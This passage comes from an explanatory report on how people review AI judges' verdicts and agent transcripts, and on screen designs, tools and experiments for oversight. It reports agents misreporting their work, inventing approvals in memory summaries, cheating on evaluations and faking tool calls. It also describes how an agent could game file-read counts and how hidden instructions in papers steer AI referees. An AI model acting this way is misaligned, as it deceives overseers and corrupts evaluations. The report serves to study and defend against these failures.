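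The rates are probably higher than they would be for agent work in general. Smyth and colleagues used only five sets of files and made them demanding, because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. The study had no human reviewers, so it doesn't show how often a false report would have fooled one. But the agents under review made the false statements without being told to mislead, so the study is better evidence about manipulation than most experiments with planted errors, even though it does not establish intent.

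Agents also write summaries for themselves. When a long task fills an agent's working memory, the agent condenses the history into notes and continues from those, a step called compaction. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) checked such notes against a record of what each agent had permission to do. In one case, the agent wrote that a colleague had approved a name change, although he had already withdrawn his approval. In two of four reruns from those notes, the agent went ahead with the change.

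False permissions appeared in 0.1% of the notes from one small open-weight model and 1.3% from another. Invented restrictions appeared in 1.2% and 2.4%. Two AI readers confirmed these cases but checked only notes that a simple filter had flagged, so they could have missed others. The rates are low, but a long run may include several compactions, and the paper-writing run had eight. A reviewer who starts reading after a note with a false permission would see an agent that appears to have approval, so a summary should link each approval to the message that gave it and include any later withdrawal.

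### Three ways to summarise a browsing agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies run at Microsoft Research with 12 people in each. All three studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Its screen lists every step in text, alongside screenshots and short summaries of groups of steps.

In the first study, a participant ordering a pizza added garlic puffs and fries. According to the log, the agent had put three items in the cart. The participant read this and believed it, but the cart held only two.

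In another task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of twelve attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants who saw these attempts noticed. Participants found the step-by-step text verbose and repetitive, and several looked at it only if the final answer seemed odd.

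For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand and left the full log available beside them. Participants judged whether an answer was correct.

| Display | What it showed | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions in order | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | A short text whose underlined phrases opened screenshots | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% | 390 seconds |
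| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of assumptions | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% | 525 seconds |

Each display in the table differs from the next by three answers, and each was tested with different questions, so the ranking may partly reflect which questions were easier. The participants' written explanations are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake more likely because a sensible plan produces a sensible flowchart even when the agent carried out a step badly.

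The specification's list of assumptions showed choices that the agent had made without asking. One participant ranked the specification first because it showed what the agent had been unable to find. However, it took more time to use, and some participants felt lost without the order of events.

The final interface combined the checklist and assumptions with the full log. Participants could click on a requirement to go to the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the old one. Half of the answers were wrong.

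| | Old screen | New screen |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Overall accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The counts in the first two rows follow from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report. By these counts, the catch rate did not change. The small rise in accuracy, which the researchers do not consider meaningful, came entirely from two fewer false overturns.

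The change in confidence could do more damage. With the old screen, people were noticeably less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so a pipeline could have sent hesitant acceptances to a second reviewer. With the new screen the difference disappeared, so hesitation would no longer have helped identify wrong answers.

These are small numbers. The 95% interval for the effect on time includes zero, and the interval for the effect on confidence in missed errors only just excludes it. Participants could also browse the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference in results between the two screens.

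A plausible reason for the false confidence is that the researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's own account. If the log wrongly recorded that the agent had met a requirement, the screen showed a green tick, which looked like the result of a check that nobody had made. The agent's errors here were honest, but a deceptive agent would get the same green ticks for false claims.

### When the tests pass

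A fixed program writes summaries such as "all tests passed". These are usually true, but they cover only what the tests check. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who use coding agents and found that some treat test results as a guarantee that the code is correct.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when such a guarantee is false. They had 36 people complete short programming tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning the code broke a requirement but passed the tests participants had to run. The instructions warned them that these tests covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

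They resolved 28 of 71 silent defects. The number of tasks that reached each stage shows that most of the other 43 got through for reasons other than a lack of checking.

| Stage | Tasks, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Aimed a check at a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Resolved it by this route | 26 |

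(Participants resolved the other two defects without a targeted check.)

In one task, the agent's code had to keep a running total of a member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this defect, and testing a cancelled charge could not. Testing a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should then be zero. Many participants ran the first two kinds of check, and some just told the agent to check its own work. In five tasks, people had evidence of the defect on the screen and misread it.

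When participants missed a defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Time was a better sign of whether they had resolved it. Tasks in which participants resolved the defect took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 minutes for the rest. A log that records "reviewer ran additional tests" would have made almost all of these reviews look diligent.

Participants seemed to pay closer attention after an obvious failure, but only briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a faultless task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence that the effect fades.

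The share of defects that people resolved ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so the average of 39% doesn't carry over to other work. The experimenters deliberately planted defects that the tests would miss. An agent that can read the tests could do the same, so the experiment fairly imitates one simple kind of manipulation. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that systems should make clear what a passing test establishes and highlight the requirements it leaves untested, but they did not try this.

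### What transcript tools do

Several tools now help people navigate transcripts. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes an open-source tool that AISI built with the company Meridian Labs. It runs "scanners" over thousands of transcripts in parallel. Each scanner processes part of a transcript and returns a result, such as whether the agent refused the task, suspected it was being tested, or called a tool that did not exist. Some scanners prompt a language model, and others search for fixed patterns. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, users can check a scanner's accuracy against examples that people have labelled. How far to trust a scanner's results therefore depends on whether someone has checked it this way.

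Transect, which AISI released in October 2026, builds on Inspect Scout and produces a report on a single run. The report puts everything on one timeline, numbered by the agent's turns. Programs supply facts from the log, such as when a person sent a message or when the agent compacted its memory. Language models label what the agent was doing at each turn, and reviewers can trace any label back to the turns it came from. AISI's *Transect* (2026) explains that a model's judgments can be wrong or misleading, so reviewers need to inspect the supporting passages and how the analysis produced those judgments.

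In the paper-writing run, the model labelled each of the main agent's 580 turns five times and gave the same label every time for about 82% of them. Pilditch and colleagues call this repeatability rather than accuracy. Like the DeepMind judge's confidence, the figure measures only consistency. To find the error rate, someone would have to compare the model's labels with labels that people assigned independently.

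Labels missing from the report can also mislead reviewers. Each turn got a single main label, so a turn spent mostly on debugging would count as debugging even if the agent also formed a hypothesis. The agent may therefore have thought about new ideas more often than the label "Hypothesising" appears, which is in only two of the 580 turns. Pilditch and colleagues conclude that a missing label is weak evidence that the behaviour was absent. A reviewer looking for sabotage should be at least as cautious about a timeline with no suspicious labels.

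Labels for the helper agents can also mislead because the model assigns them from the main agent's instructions. A "reviewer" marker on the timeline shows that the main agent asked for a review, but the helper may have done something else, or nothing useful. When Pilditch and colleagues tried to work out why agents had opened files that others had written, 558 of 922 cases remained unclear. The tool showed them as unclear, which is better for a human reviewer than a guess.

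Programs can also check a finished product against outside records. The agent's paper cited 46 references, and an automatic search of three registries found no match for 18 of them. The same search found no match for 4 of the 69 references in the paper that human researchers had written on the same question. A reference without a match may still exist, but a reviewer with limited time would know which references to look up first.

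Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, is built for questions about many transcripts at once. *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (Transluce, 2026) describes using it to investigate why a newer coding model scored lower than its predecessor. In under an hour, Docent traced the drop to time limits. The newer model ran out of time in 49% of attempts, compared with 29% for the older one, but did better on tasks where neither ran out. A program can confirm this answer by counting timeouts, so the success is weaker evidence of how well such a tool would find events that cannot be checked that way.

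None of this establishes how much the tools raise a reviewer's catch rate. Measuring that would take an experiment in which some people review transcripts with a tool and others review the same transcripts without it. The last Microsoft study comes closest, and in it links and highlights saved reviewers time but did not help them catch more.

### Finding cheating with AI reviewers

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has described in unusual detail a pipeline it used to find out how often agents had cheated in its evaluations, for example by looking up the answer online. CAISI used the pipeline because it had too many transcripts to read them all.

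CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which several AI models read each transcript, along with a list of known ways to cheat, examples of what does and does not count, and the intended solution to the task. For each suspected case, a model returns a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. The system averages the confidence across models, and CAISI's published results count cases with an average of at least 5.

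The message numbers let a person go straight to the passage and decide whether the AI reviewer was right. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with "overzealous" AI reviewers that flag too much, such as every internet search. People can then dismiss the false alarms and use them to tighten the rules. Giving the AI reviewers the intended solution made them much more reliable, because they had been flagging legitimate solutions that only looked odd.

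Averaging makes the results steadier, but it can hide a high score from a minority of the models. If three models gave confidences of 9, 3 and 2, the average would be 4.7 and the case would be dropped, although one model's confidence was close to the maximum. A review system can avoid this by showing the separate scores or sending any case with one very high score to a person.

CAISI confirmed that cheating had produced a successful solution in at least 0.3% of logs on Cybench, a set of security challenges, and at least 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. At a rate of 0.1%, someone reading 100 random logs would have about a 10% chance of seeing at least one case, so an AI filter was the only practical way to find them.

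CAISI calls these figures lower bounds. Human checks remove the filter's false alarms, but they can't recover cases it never flagged. The models were also from 2025. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

The agents that looked up answers left their searches in the log. An agent could try to hide a shortcut by describing it as routine, and a model reading that description might accept it. CAISI's results therefore show that this kind of pipeline can find cheating that agents leave visible in the log.

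### One summary line, rewritten

These findings suggest how to write a better summary. Suppose, in an invented example, that an agent has to fix a fault in the way a payments service handles refunds and then look for similar faults in the rest of the code. The AI judge passes its work and gives the reviewer one line:

"The agent fixed the refund fault, reviewed the code, found no similar problems and confirmed that all tests pass."

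The sentence contains four claims, and the reviewer can't see where any of them came from. A better screen separates them.

| Claim | Source | Link opens |
|---|---|---|
| The agent changed how refunds reduce a balance. | Program, from the edit | Turn 212, the changed lines |
| All 18 tests passed. None of them ran the changed lines. | Program, from the test results | Turn 240, the test output |
| The agent opened 31 of 42 files. | Program, from the tool results | The list of files, with the share of each that it read |
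| The agent found no similar problems. | Agent's statement, with no supporting step | Turn 251, the final report |

Below the table, the screen states what was left out:

- **Not examined by the agent:** 11 files, including the one that handles partial refunds.
- **Not examined by the AI judge:** turns 90 to 130, and the work of two helper agents whose logs the pipeline did not keep.

The original line gave the reviewer no reason to doubt the verdict. Now she can see that the tests don't show whether the fix works, that the agent never opened the file most likely to contain a similar fault, and that the judge's approval doesn't cover everything that happened. She can open the file herself or send the case back.

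Each link should lead to evidence of the event, not to the agent's sentence about it. In the pizza order, the log entry for "three items added" would have seemed to confirm the mistake, which a link to the cart would have exposed. A program can enforce part of this rule by accepting only tool results as sources and labelling everything else as the agent's statement. It can't tell whether the linked passage supports the claim, so the reviewer still has to read it. Smyth and colleagues cite two 2026 papers that describe similar checks of agents' claims against evidence, called claim-to-evidence ledgers.

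No experiment has tested this exact screen. The Microsoft result gives reason to doubt that links alone would raise the catch rate, and a neat table could create the same false confidence as the green ticks. There is better evidence for listing the unexamined material, because agents almost never reported defects when they had not fully read the evidence for them. The list also gives the reviewer something to do besides agree with claims that look well sourced.

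If the program counts a file as read once a single line appears, a manipulative agent could get a perfect score by printing one line from each of the 42 files, so the table gives the share of each file that the agent read. Even agents with no known reason to game the count can look thorough by the looser measure. In 17.8% of the runs in which agents opened every file, they read less than half of the lines.

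The agent might also tamper with the record. Smyth and colleagues discuss the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They report that the evaluator METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. A link to a faked result would look as sound as any other, so the pipeline has to record tool results itself, somewhere the agent can't edit them.

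## Showing the raw input

A link to the evidence shows the reviewer one piece of the raw input at a time. A screen can also show her all of it from the start, so she can judge the case herself instead of checking the AI's account. She can then find errors she couldn't find from the output alone, like the one in the answer about the second floor.

Reviewers can see the raw input and still not use it, as with the radiologists who followed wrong labels despite having the whole image in front of them. Showing the raw input makes it possible to catch some errors, but how many a reviewer catches also depends on what else is on the screen and how much she has to read.

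### What a source adds to the output

In one experiment, Kumar and colleagues used an AI judge to check 632 sentences from news summaries, about half of them faulty, and varied what else the judge saw.

| Shown with the summary | Faulty sentences flagged | Sound sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% |
| The news article | 84% | 31% |
| The article and a correct summary by a person | 93% | 70% |

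Without the article, the judge caught nearly every error, but only because it flagged nearly every sentence. With the article, it caught slightly fewer errors but flagged far fewer sound sentences. The gap between the share of erroneous sentences it flagged and the share of sound ones rose from 13 percentage points to more than 50.

Adding a correct summary undid most of that improvement. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge compared the two summaries because that was easier than checking against the article. Checking a sentence against an article requires finding the right passage first. A good summary leaves things out, so a true sentence could look unsupported because the correct summary didn't mention it. On questions with one right answer, giving the judge that answer as well as the source improved its performance.

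In another test, the judge made more false complaints when given the wrong source than when given none. It averaged 12.4 false complaints per sound answer without a source, 7.5 with the right source and 20.9 with a source that belonged to a different question. A pipeline that attaches the wrong file to a case may therefore do more damage than one that attaches nothing.

Examining the output more closely did not make up for the lack of raw input. When the researchers added a program that searched each answer for contradictions with itself, the share of marked errors that the judge found fell from 65% to 30%. The answers were internally consistent and disagreed only with their sources. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, most people who rejected ChatGPT's wrong explanations had noticed contradictions, and they would have found few in answers like these.

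These experiments tested only AI judges, and no person read a verdict. The results that depend on the judge's information, rather than its skill, still apply to people. If a true report that the passages have a gap looks the same on the screen as a false one, no reviewer can tell them apart from the screen alone. An expert on building costs might find the answer odd, but she still wouldn't know what the passages contained.

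The sizes of the effects don't carry over to people. A person without the article would probably not flag 80% of sound sentences, and a person with it might not read to the end. She might also check an answer against an AI summary instead of the source beside it, as the judge seems to have done. That would fit the finding by Vasconcelos and colleagues that people weigh the effort of checking, but Kumar and colleagues did not test whether people take this shortcut.

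Their work also shows how much "raw input" has to include. In one test, an AI system revised its answers using feedback from a judge that had seen the user's request but not the separate requirements on format and length. The share of requirements the answers met fell by 8 percentage points. According to Kumar and colleagues, standard templates for AI judges have no place for such instructions, or for the tools a system used. A reviewer needs to see all the requirements and context that applied to the output. For a social media post, that means the rule and the surrounding conversation, and for an AI agent, the instructions and permissions it had when it acted.

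### Text that only the machine reads

A person and a machine can read different text in the same file. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) reported that research papers from 14 institutions in eight countries contained hidden instructions asking AI systems for a positive assessment. Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers* puts the number of papers at 17, all preprints, which researchers post online before peer review. The authors evidently expected referees, the researchers who assess papers for a journal or conference, to hand the work to a chatbot.

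*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025), a commentary, raised the count to 18 and called that a likely underestimate, because authors could remove the hidden text before publication. One author planned to withdraw the manuscript, while another defended the text as a test of referees who misuse AI.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had already forbidden its 2025 referees to write reviews with AI. Even so, ICML's *Publication Ethics* calls the hidden requests misconduct and compares them to bribing a referee who isn't supposed to accept bribes. The organisers found them in a handful of accepted papers but let the papers stand because the conference was about a week away. Under ICML's harsher policy for 2026, *Peer-review Ethics*, an author who hides such a request can lose every paper they submitted to the conference, whether or not all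 the co-authors knew. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) treats the practice as collusion if it results in a positive AI-written review.

Organisers then used the same gap to catch careless referees. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICML 2026 added text to every submitted paper so that a review written by an AI system would contain a recognisable trace. The organisers found the trace in 795 reviews by 506 referees who had agreed not to use any AI, and rejected 497 papers as a penalty. In tests before the deadline, most AI models had followed the added text more than 80% of the time.

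Agarwal and colleagues admit that their check may catch only the most careless cases. In a survey after the conference, 22.5% of respondents under the ban said they had used an AI model anyway (Dudík, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*). An editor therefore can't assume that a review is based only on what a person would see in the paper.

Hidden text can also mislead a person who finds it. NeurIPS, another large AI conference, adopted the method in 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the referee Sören Auer found the text in the first paper he was reviewing, assumed the authors had put it there, and rejected the paper. He withdrew his objection after finding hidden text in a second paper and seeing other researchers discuss it online. The organisers have been telling referees who notice the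 text not to penalise the paper.

By November 2026, hidden instructions had reached journals. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that the publisher of *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering* has retracted a paper that contained one. Nick Brown, who looks for such cases, found one in a preprint and told Retraction Watch that it was missing from the journal version. Someone reading the published article to explain an AI system's praise would not have seen the instruction.

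Still, a referee who reads the paper herself is well protected against these instructions even if she never sees them, because they are addressed to the machine and don't make a weak proof look stronger to her. If the AI judge praises a paper she finds poor, she can overturn the verdict without knowing why it was wrong.

### Images that mislead both readers

This protection disappears when someone alters the content the person relies on. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) used an AI system to alter mammograms, adding signs of cancer to healthy images or removing them from images of cancers. They tested the altered images on a diagnostic AI and on five radiologists who specialised in breast imaging.

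The diagnostic AI correctly classified 363 of the original images but misclassified the altered versions of 251 of them (69.1%). It was most vulnerable when the alteration had removed a cancer, and classified 42 of 44 such images as clear.

The radiologists saw 436 images, half of them altered, and said whether each was real. They then studied 100 pairs of real and altered images side by side, and judged a new set of 440. The table gives their results before and after that training. Real images count as doubted if the radiologist called them fake or was unsure.

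| Experience | Altered images spotted | Real images doubted |
|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29%, then 30% | 6%, then 15% |
| 13 years | 51%, then 65% | 35%, then 51% |
| 12 years | 35%, then 51% | 0%, then 3% |
| 7 years | 71%, then 70% | 6%, then 5% |
| Under 1 year | 44%, then 27% | 39%, then 35% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that training showed promise, but the right-hand column gives reason for doubt. Only the radiologist with 12 years' experience clearly got better at telling real images from altered ones. The one with 13 years' experience spotted more altered images, but mainly by doubting more images of both kinds. The least experienced ended up doubting real images more often than altered ones. Years of practice didn't predict success, as the best result came from a radiologist with seven.

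Outside an experiment, altered images would presumably be rare, so even the best of these readers would struggle. Suppose that 100 images in 100,000 have been altered. At her rates before training, she would spot 71 of them and raise about 6,000 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in 85 would be right. Hospital staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms. False alarms at this rate would do too much harm to be acceptable, though Zhou and colleagues suggest that the harm may be acceptably low.

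The radiologists weren't asked for a diagnosis, so the experiment doesn't show how often the altered images would have led to a wrong one. They also worked without the patient's history or earlier scans, which Zhou and colleagues expect would expose a wholly substituted image. But if someone has removed a cancer from an image, a radiologist who accepts the image as real may well agree with the AI that the patient is healthy, and their agreement wouldn't confirm the diagnosis because both relied on the same false image.

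Zhou and colleagues say that alterations too faint for a person to see are easier to deal with. They change the AI's output but not the visible signs of disease, so a radiologist can notice that the output doesn't match the picture. In this respect they resemble the hidden instructions in papers.

### Showing what the judge received

In each of these cases the reviewer needs something that the original document, displayed in the ordinary way, doesn't give her.

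| What went wrong | Case | What the screen should add |
|---|---|---|
| The judge read something she can't see | Papers with hidden instructions | The input as the judge received it |
| She can see something the judge never got | The passages on building costs | A list of what the judge received |
| Both saw the same altered material | The mammograms | Where the material came from, and an earlier copy |
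| The file changed after the verdict | The preprint and its journal version | A copy saved when the judge ran |

The screen should show the exact input the judge received, label the source of each part, and mark where the input differs from what the reviewer would ordinarily see. The pipeline has to save the input when the judge runs, because a file fetched again later may have changed.

The reviewer and the AI can also see different inputs without anyone meaning to mislead. Some of the mammograms measured 4,096 by 3,328 pixels, and Zhou and colleagues shrank them to 1,728 by 1,408 before their AI read them. A radiologist looking at the original would have more than five times as many pixels. If she found a tiny spot that the AI had missed, she would need to know that shrinking the image might have removed it. The same problem occurs when a pipeline cuts a long document to fit the AI judge's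 input limit.

A warning that only says "hidden text found" would be nearly useless. At ICML 2026 it would have appeared on all of the more than 24,000 papers, because the organisers had put hidden text in each one. Ordinary files also contain text that most people never see, such as image descriptions for blind readers. The warning should show the text and whether it came from the author, the organisers or the pipeline, which Auer needed to know before he rejected the paper. A fixed program should make the comparison, because an AI judge that has obeyed a hidden instruction may not report it.

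Finding an instruction doesn't settle the verdict, though, because a dishonest author may still have written a good paper. The pipeline can run the judge again on only what a person would see and show the reviewer both verdicts. If they differ, she has good reason to discard the first, provided the judge usually gives the same verdict when it reads the same input twice. If they agree, she still has to assess the paper. None of the works above tested such a display on people.

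When an image has been altered, the person and the machine receive the same pixels, so the screen has no difference to point out. The defence has to come from the file's history. The screen could show whether the image came straight from the scanner or passed through an outside system. It could also place last year's scan beside it. This helps only if the record of the file's history is harder to forge than the image.

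### What moderators pay for looking

Content moderation has the strongest reasons not to show human reviewers everything. Suppose a platform gets a million posts a day. At 20 seconds each, reading them all would take more than 5,500 hours, or about 700 eight-hour shifts. If an AI judge flags 2% of the posts and moderators read only those, they need about 14 shifts. They can then clear harmless posts that the judge flagged, but they never see the harmful ones it passed.

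Some of the material also hurts the people who look at it, and two experiments tested ways to reduce the harm. *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers* (Karunakaran and Ramakrishan, 2019) found in a live review operation that greyscale images eased the emotional impact, while completely blurred images made the work difficult. In *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (Das, Dang and Lease, 2020), people could uncover blurred images as needed, which reduced the emotional impact without making their work slower or less accurate.

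These results favour a review screen that blurs the image and lets the moderator decide how much of the original to reveal. However, she will uncover only the parts she thinks matter, so someone trying to get an image past her can put the offending detail where she is unlikely to look.

When reviewers are short of time, designers are tempted to show them explanations instead of the raw input. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese et al., 2024) found that structured explanations, which tag the parts of a post that break a rule, cut professional moderators' decision time by 7.4%. General explanations made no difference to speed, and moderators often ignored them. Tags have an advantage over a paragraph of reasoning because they keep the raw input in view. But faster decisions are not evidence that moderators catch more violations, and the radiology experiments give reason to worry that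 moderators will miss violations the tags leave unmarked.

In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022), people read comments to decide in advance where to trust the AI, instead of checking its individual verdicts. They searched a collection of comments for a word, looked at how well the AI had judged the comments that contained it, and, if satisfied, made the word a rule. After that, the AI could act on a comment it considered toxic only if the comment contained one of the chosen words.

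In an experiment with 240 crowdworkers, these rules made the AI's removals more precise, meaning that a larger share of the flagged comments were toxic. When the AI was trained on comments from the same community, combining it with these rules beat both the AI alone and simple keyword rules. When it was trained on other material, the rules still improved it, but keyword rules alone did better. Lai and colleagues had once run a version of their model on a Reddit forum, and the moderators asked them to shut it down because of its false alarms.

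The method saves a lot of reading, but the experiment didn't try to measure how many toxic comments got through. Comments that the rules didn't cover stayed up, as they would in many volunteer communities. The method also depends on future comments resembling the ones that people inspected. A user who works out which words matter can avoid them, and no person will see the resulting comment. That may be acceptable for rude comments on a forum, but not for sabotage by an AI agent.

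Reading the original doesn't guarantee agreement either. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) cites an audit in which pairs of people who judged the same Reddit comment disagreed 23% of the time. It presents a model that predicts which cases will divide a team of moderators and sends those to a panel. In a simulation on a large set of comments, using panels for a third of the cases gave nearly the same consistency as using them for all cases. On a smaller set, judged by a real forum's rule, this required panels for 60% of the cases. Some raw input therefore needs several readers, which multiplies the work. A pipeline that measures its reviewers against a single correct answer will also count some honest disagreement as error.

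Even the original input can mislead reviewers. In *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) had 50 people judge real disputes between customers and merchants on the Chinese review platform Dianping. People who read both sides' statements without advice showed five biases in favour of the more powerful party, which can cite rules or offer compensation. Others also saw suggestions labelled as coming from an AI, which reduced most of the biases but amplified a few.

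Li and colleagues had prepared the suggestions from real moderators' judgments, so the result doesn't show what an actual AI judge would do. It suggests, though, that a neutral summary may sometimes serve a reviewer better than the words of a party with a stake in the outcome. An AI agent's own description of its work carries the same risk.

### Full, on demand or in extracts

A workable rule starts from how long the material takes to read and what a missed error would cost.

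| Display | When to use it | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| In full | She can read it in the time available, or a miss would do enough harm to justify more time | Time and attention, and sometimes her wellbeing |
| On demand | The material is distressing, or most cases are routine and a wrong verdict usually shows some sign on the main screen | Errors in cases that look normal |
| In extracts | Nobody could read it all | Whatever the selection left out |

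By this rule, the screen should show the three passages about building costs in full, because they take a minute to read and a reviewer can't tell from the answer alone that anything is wrong. A violent image can stay blurred until the moderator asks to see it. An agent's run of 13 million tokens has to be shown in extracts, however serious the stakes.

Showing material on demand is a weak safeguard, though it is attractive because it takes up almost no space and lets a team say that reviewers had access to everything. The medical students in the prescribing experiment had a drug reference one click away and relied on the alerts anyway. People open the original when something bothers them, and a competent manipulator makes sure that nothing looks wrong. If the pipeline relies on this option, the original should open automatically whenever the judge's input differs from the human view.

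AI judges did almost as well with short extracts as with whole documents, though they made slightly more false complaints. But Kumar and colleagues chose the extracts that were closest to the claims in the output. This works well for catching false statements but less well for catching omissions. If a summary of a drug trial never mentions a side effect, it contains no claim about side effects to match against the source, so the extract may leave them out too. A second extract, chosen from the source without reference to the output, would include some of what the first one missed.

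The rule also gives the people under review some influence over what the reviewer sees. Anyone who knows that long files arrive as extracts and distressing images arrive blurred can write a long file or add a distressing image. A case that is much longer or more unpleasant than others of its kind should therefore get more of the reviewer's time, and the pipeline shouldn't show her less of it only because it is long or unpleasant.

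## When the verdict appears and what the reviewer must record

Reviewers who see the same material can reach different decisions depending on whether the screen shows the AI's verdict before or after they have looked at the case. A designer can choose among three procedures, which the table applies to the second-floor case.

| Procedure | What the reviewer does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
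| Verdict first | Reads "no error found", then the answer and the three passages | She stops looking, or looks only for confirmation |
| Own judgment first | Reads the answer and the passages, records "contradicts its source", then sees the verdict | She gives up a correct judgment to match the verdict |
| Verdict on request | Reads the answer and the passages, and presses a button if she wants the verdict | She asks when she is least sure, which is when a wrong verdict can most easily sway her |

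Recording a judgment before the verdict appears should reduce automation bias, because the reviewer has to read the passages instead of simply accepting the verdict. Once she sees it, she can compare it with her own judgment, so she will notice a disagreement.

A reviewer who commits first can still anchor on the AI's score. The essay reviewer from the earlier example might record a 4, see the AI's 9 and settle on 6, two points above her own mark. She can also anchor on her first impression. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes physicians who dismiss accurate AI suggestions in favour of what they first thought. Committing first could therefore raise the false overturn rate along with the catch rate.

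### Making people think before they take advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested all three procedures in *To Trust or to Think*, a study of cognitive forcing, which means interrupting a quick decision so that the person has to think at the moment of deciding. 199 online workers looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a lower-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and was right for three-quarters of the meals. When it was wrong, it suggested replacing an ingredient other than the one with the most carbohydrate.

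Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, participants made their own choice first, clicked a button to see the suggestion, or waited 30 seconds for it to appear. The table shows how often they picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
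| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing raised the catch rate from 8% to 27%, but people with no AI did far better. By these averages, forcing also lowered people's accuracy on the meals the AI got right, from about 72% when they saw its suggestion at once to about 67%.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another. The experiment therefore supports slowing people down, but not choosing a first judgment over a button or a 30-second wait. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, which suggests that reviewers are poor judges of review screens. If a team lets its reviewers vote on the procedure, they may choose the one that catches the fewest errors.

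Buçinca and colleagues also checked whether forcing helps only people who enjoy hard thinking. Those people gained more than others on the whole task, which included choosing the best replacement. Spotting the ingredient the AI had overlooked is closer to a reviewer's job, and the two groups improved about equally at it (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%).

However, *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

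### Heart sounds and a failing AI

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested only the effect of making a judgment before seeing the AI's recommendation. They asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's recommendation before they heard each recording. The other half classified the sound first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

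The instructions said to everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. The researchers had actually set its answers so that it was correct on 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, the picture shown with each sound also came from a different recording, as an extra clue that something had gone wrong.

Judging first brought no overall benefit. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so accuracy there equals the catch rate, and random guessing would have scored 50%. Physicians who judged first scored 52.1% and those who saw the AI first scored 64.6%, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

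This reversal is weak evidence that judging first does harm. The reported averages and spreads give a 95% interval of about −2 to 27 points for the gap in that block, so chance could explain it. The trial does show that the procedure failed when physicians revised their first judgments. Those judgments were about as accurate in the last block as at the start, but the final answers were worse. Because there were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong, accuracy could fall only if physicians changed right answers to match the AI's.

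The physicians' confidence in their first judgments also declined, although their accuracy did not. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that they doubted themselves instead of the AI. Only 6 of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when asked directly about changes in the system.

### Why the results differ

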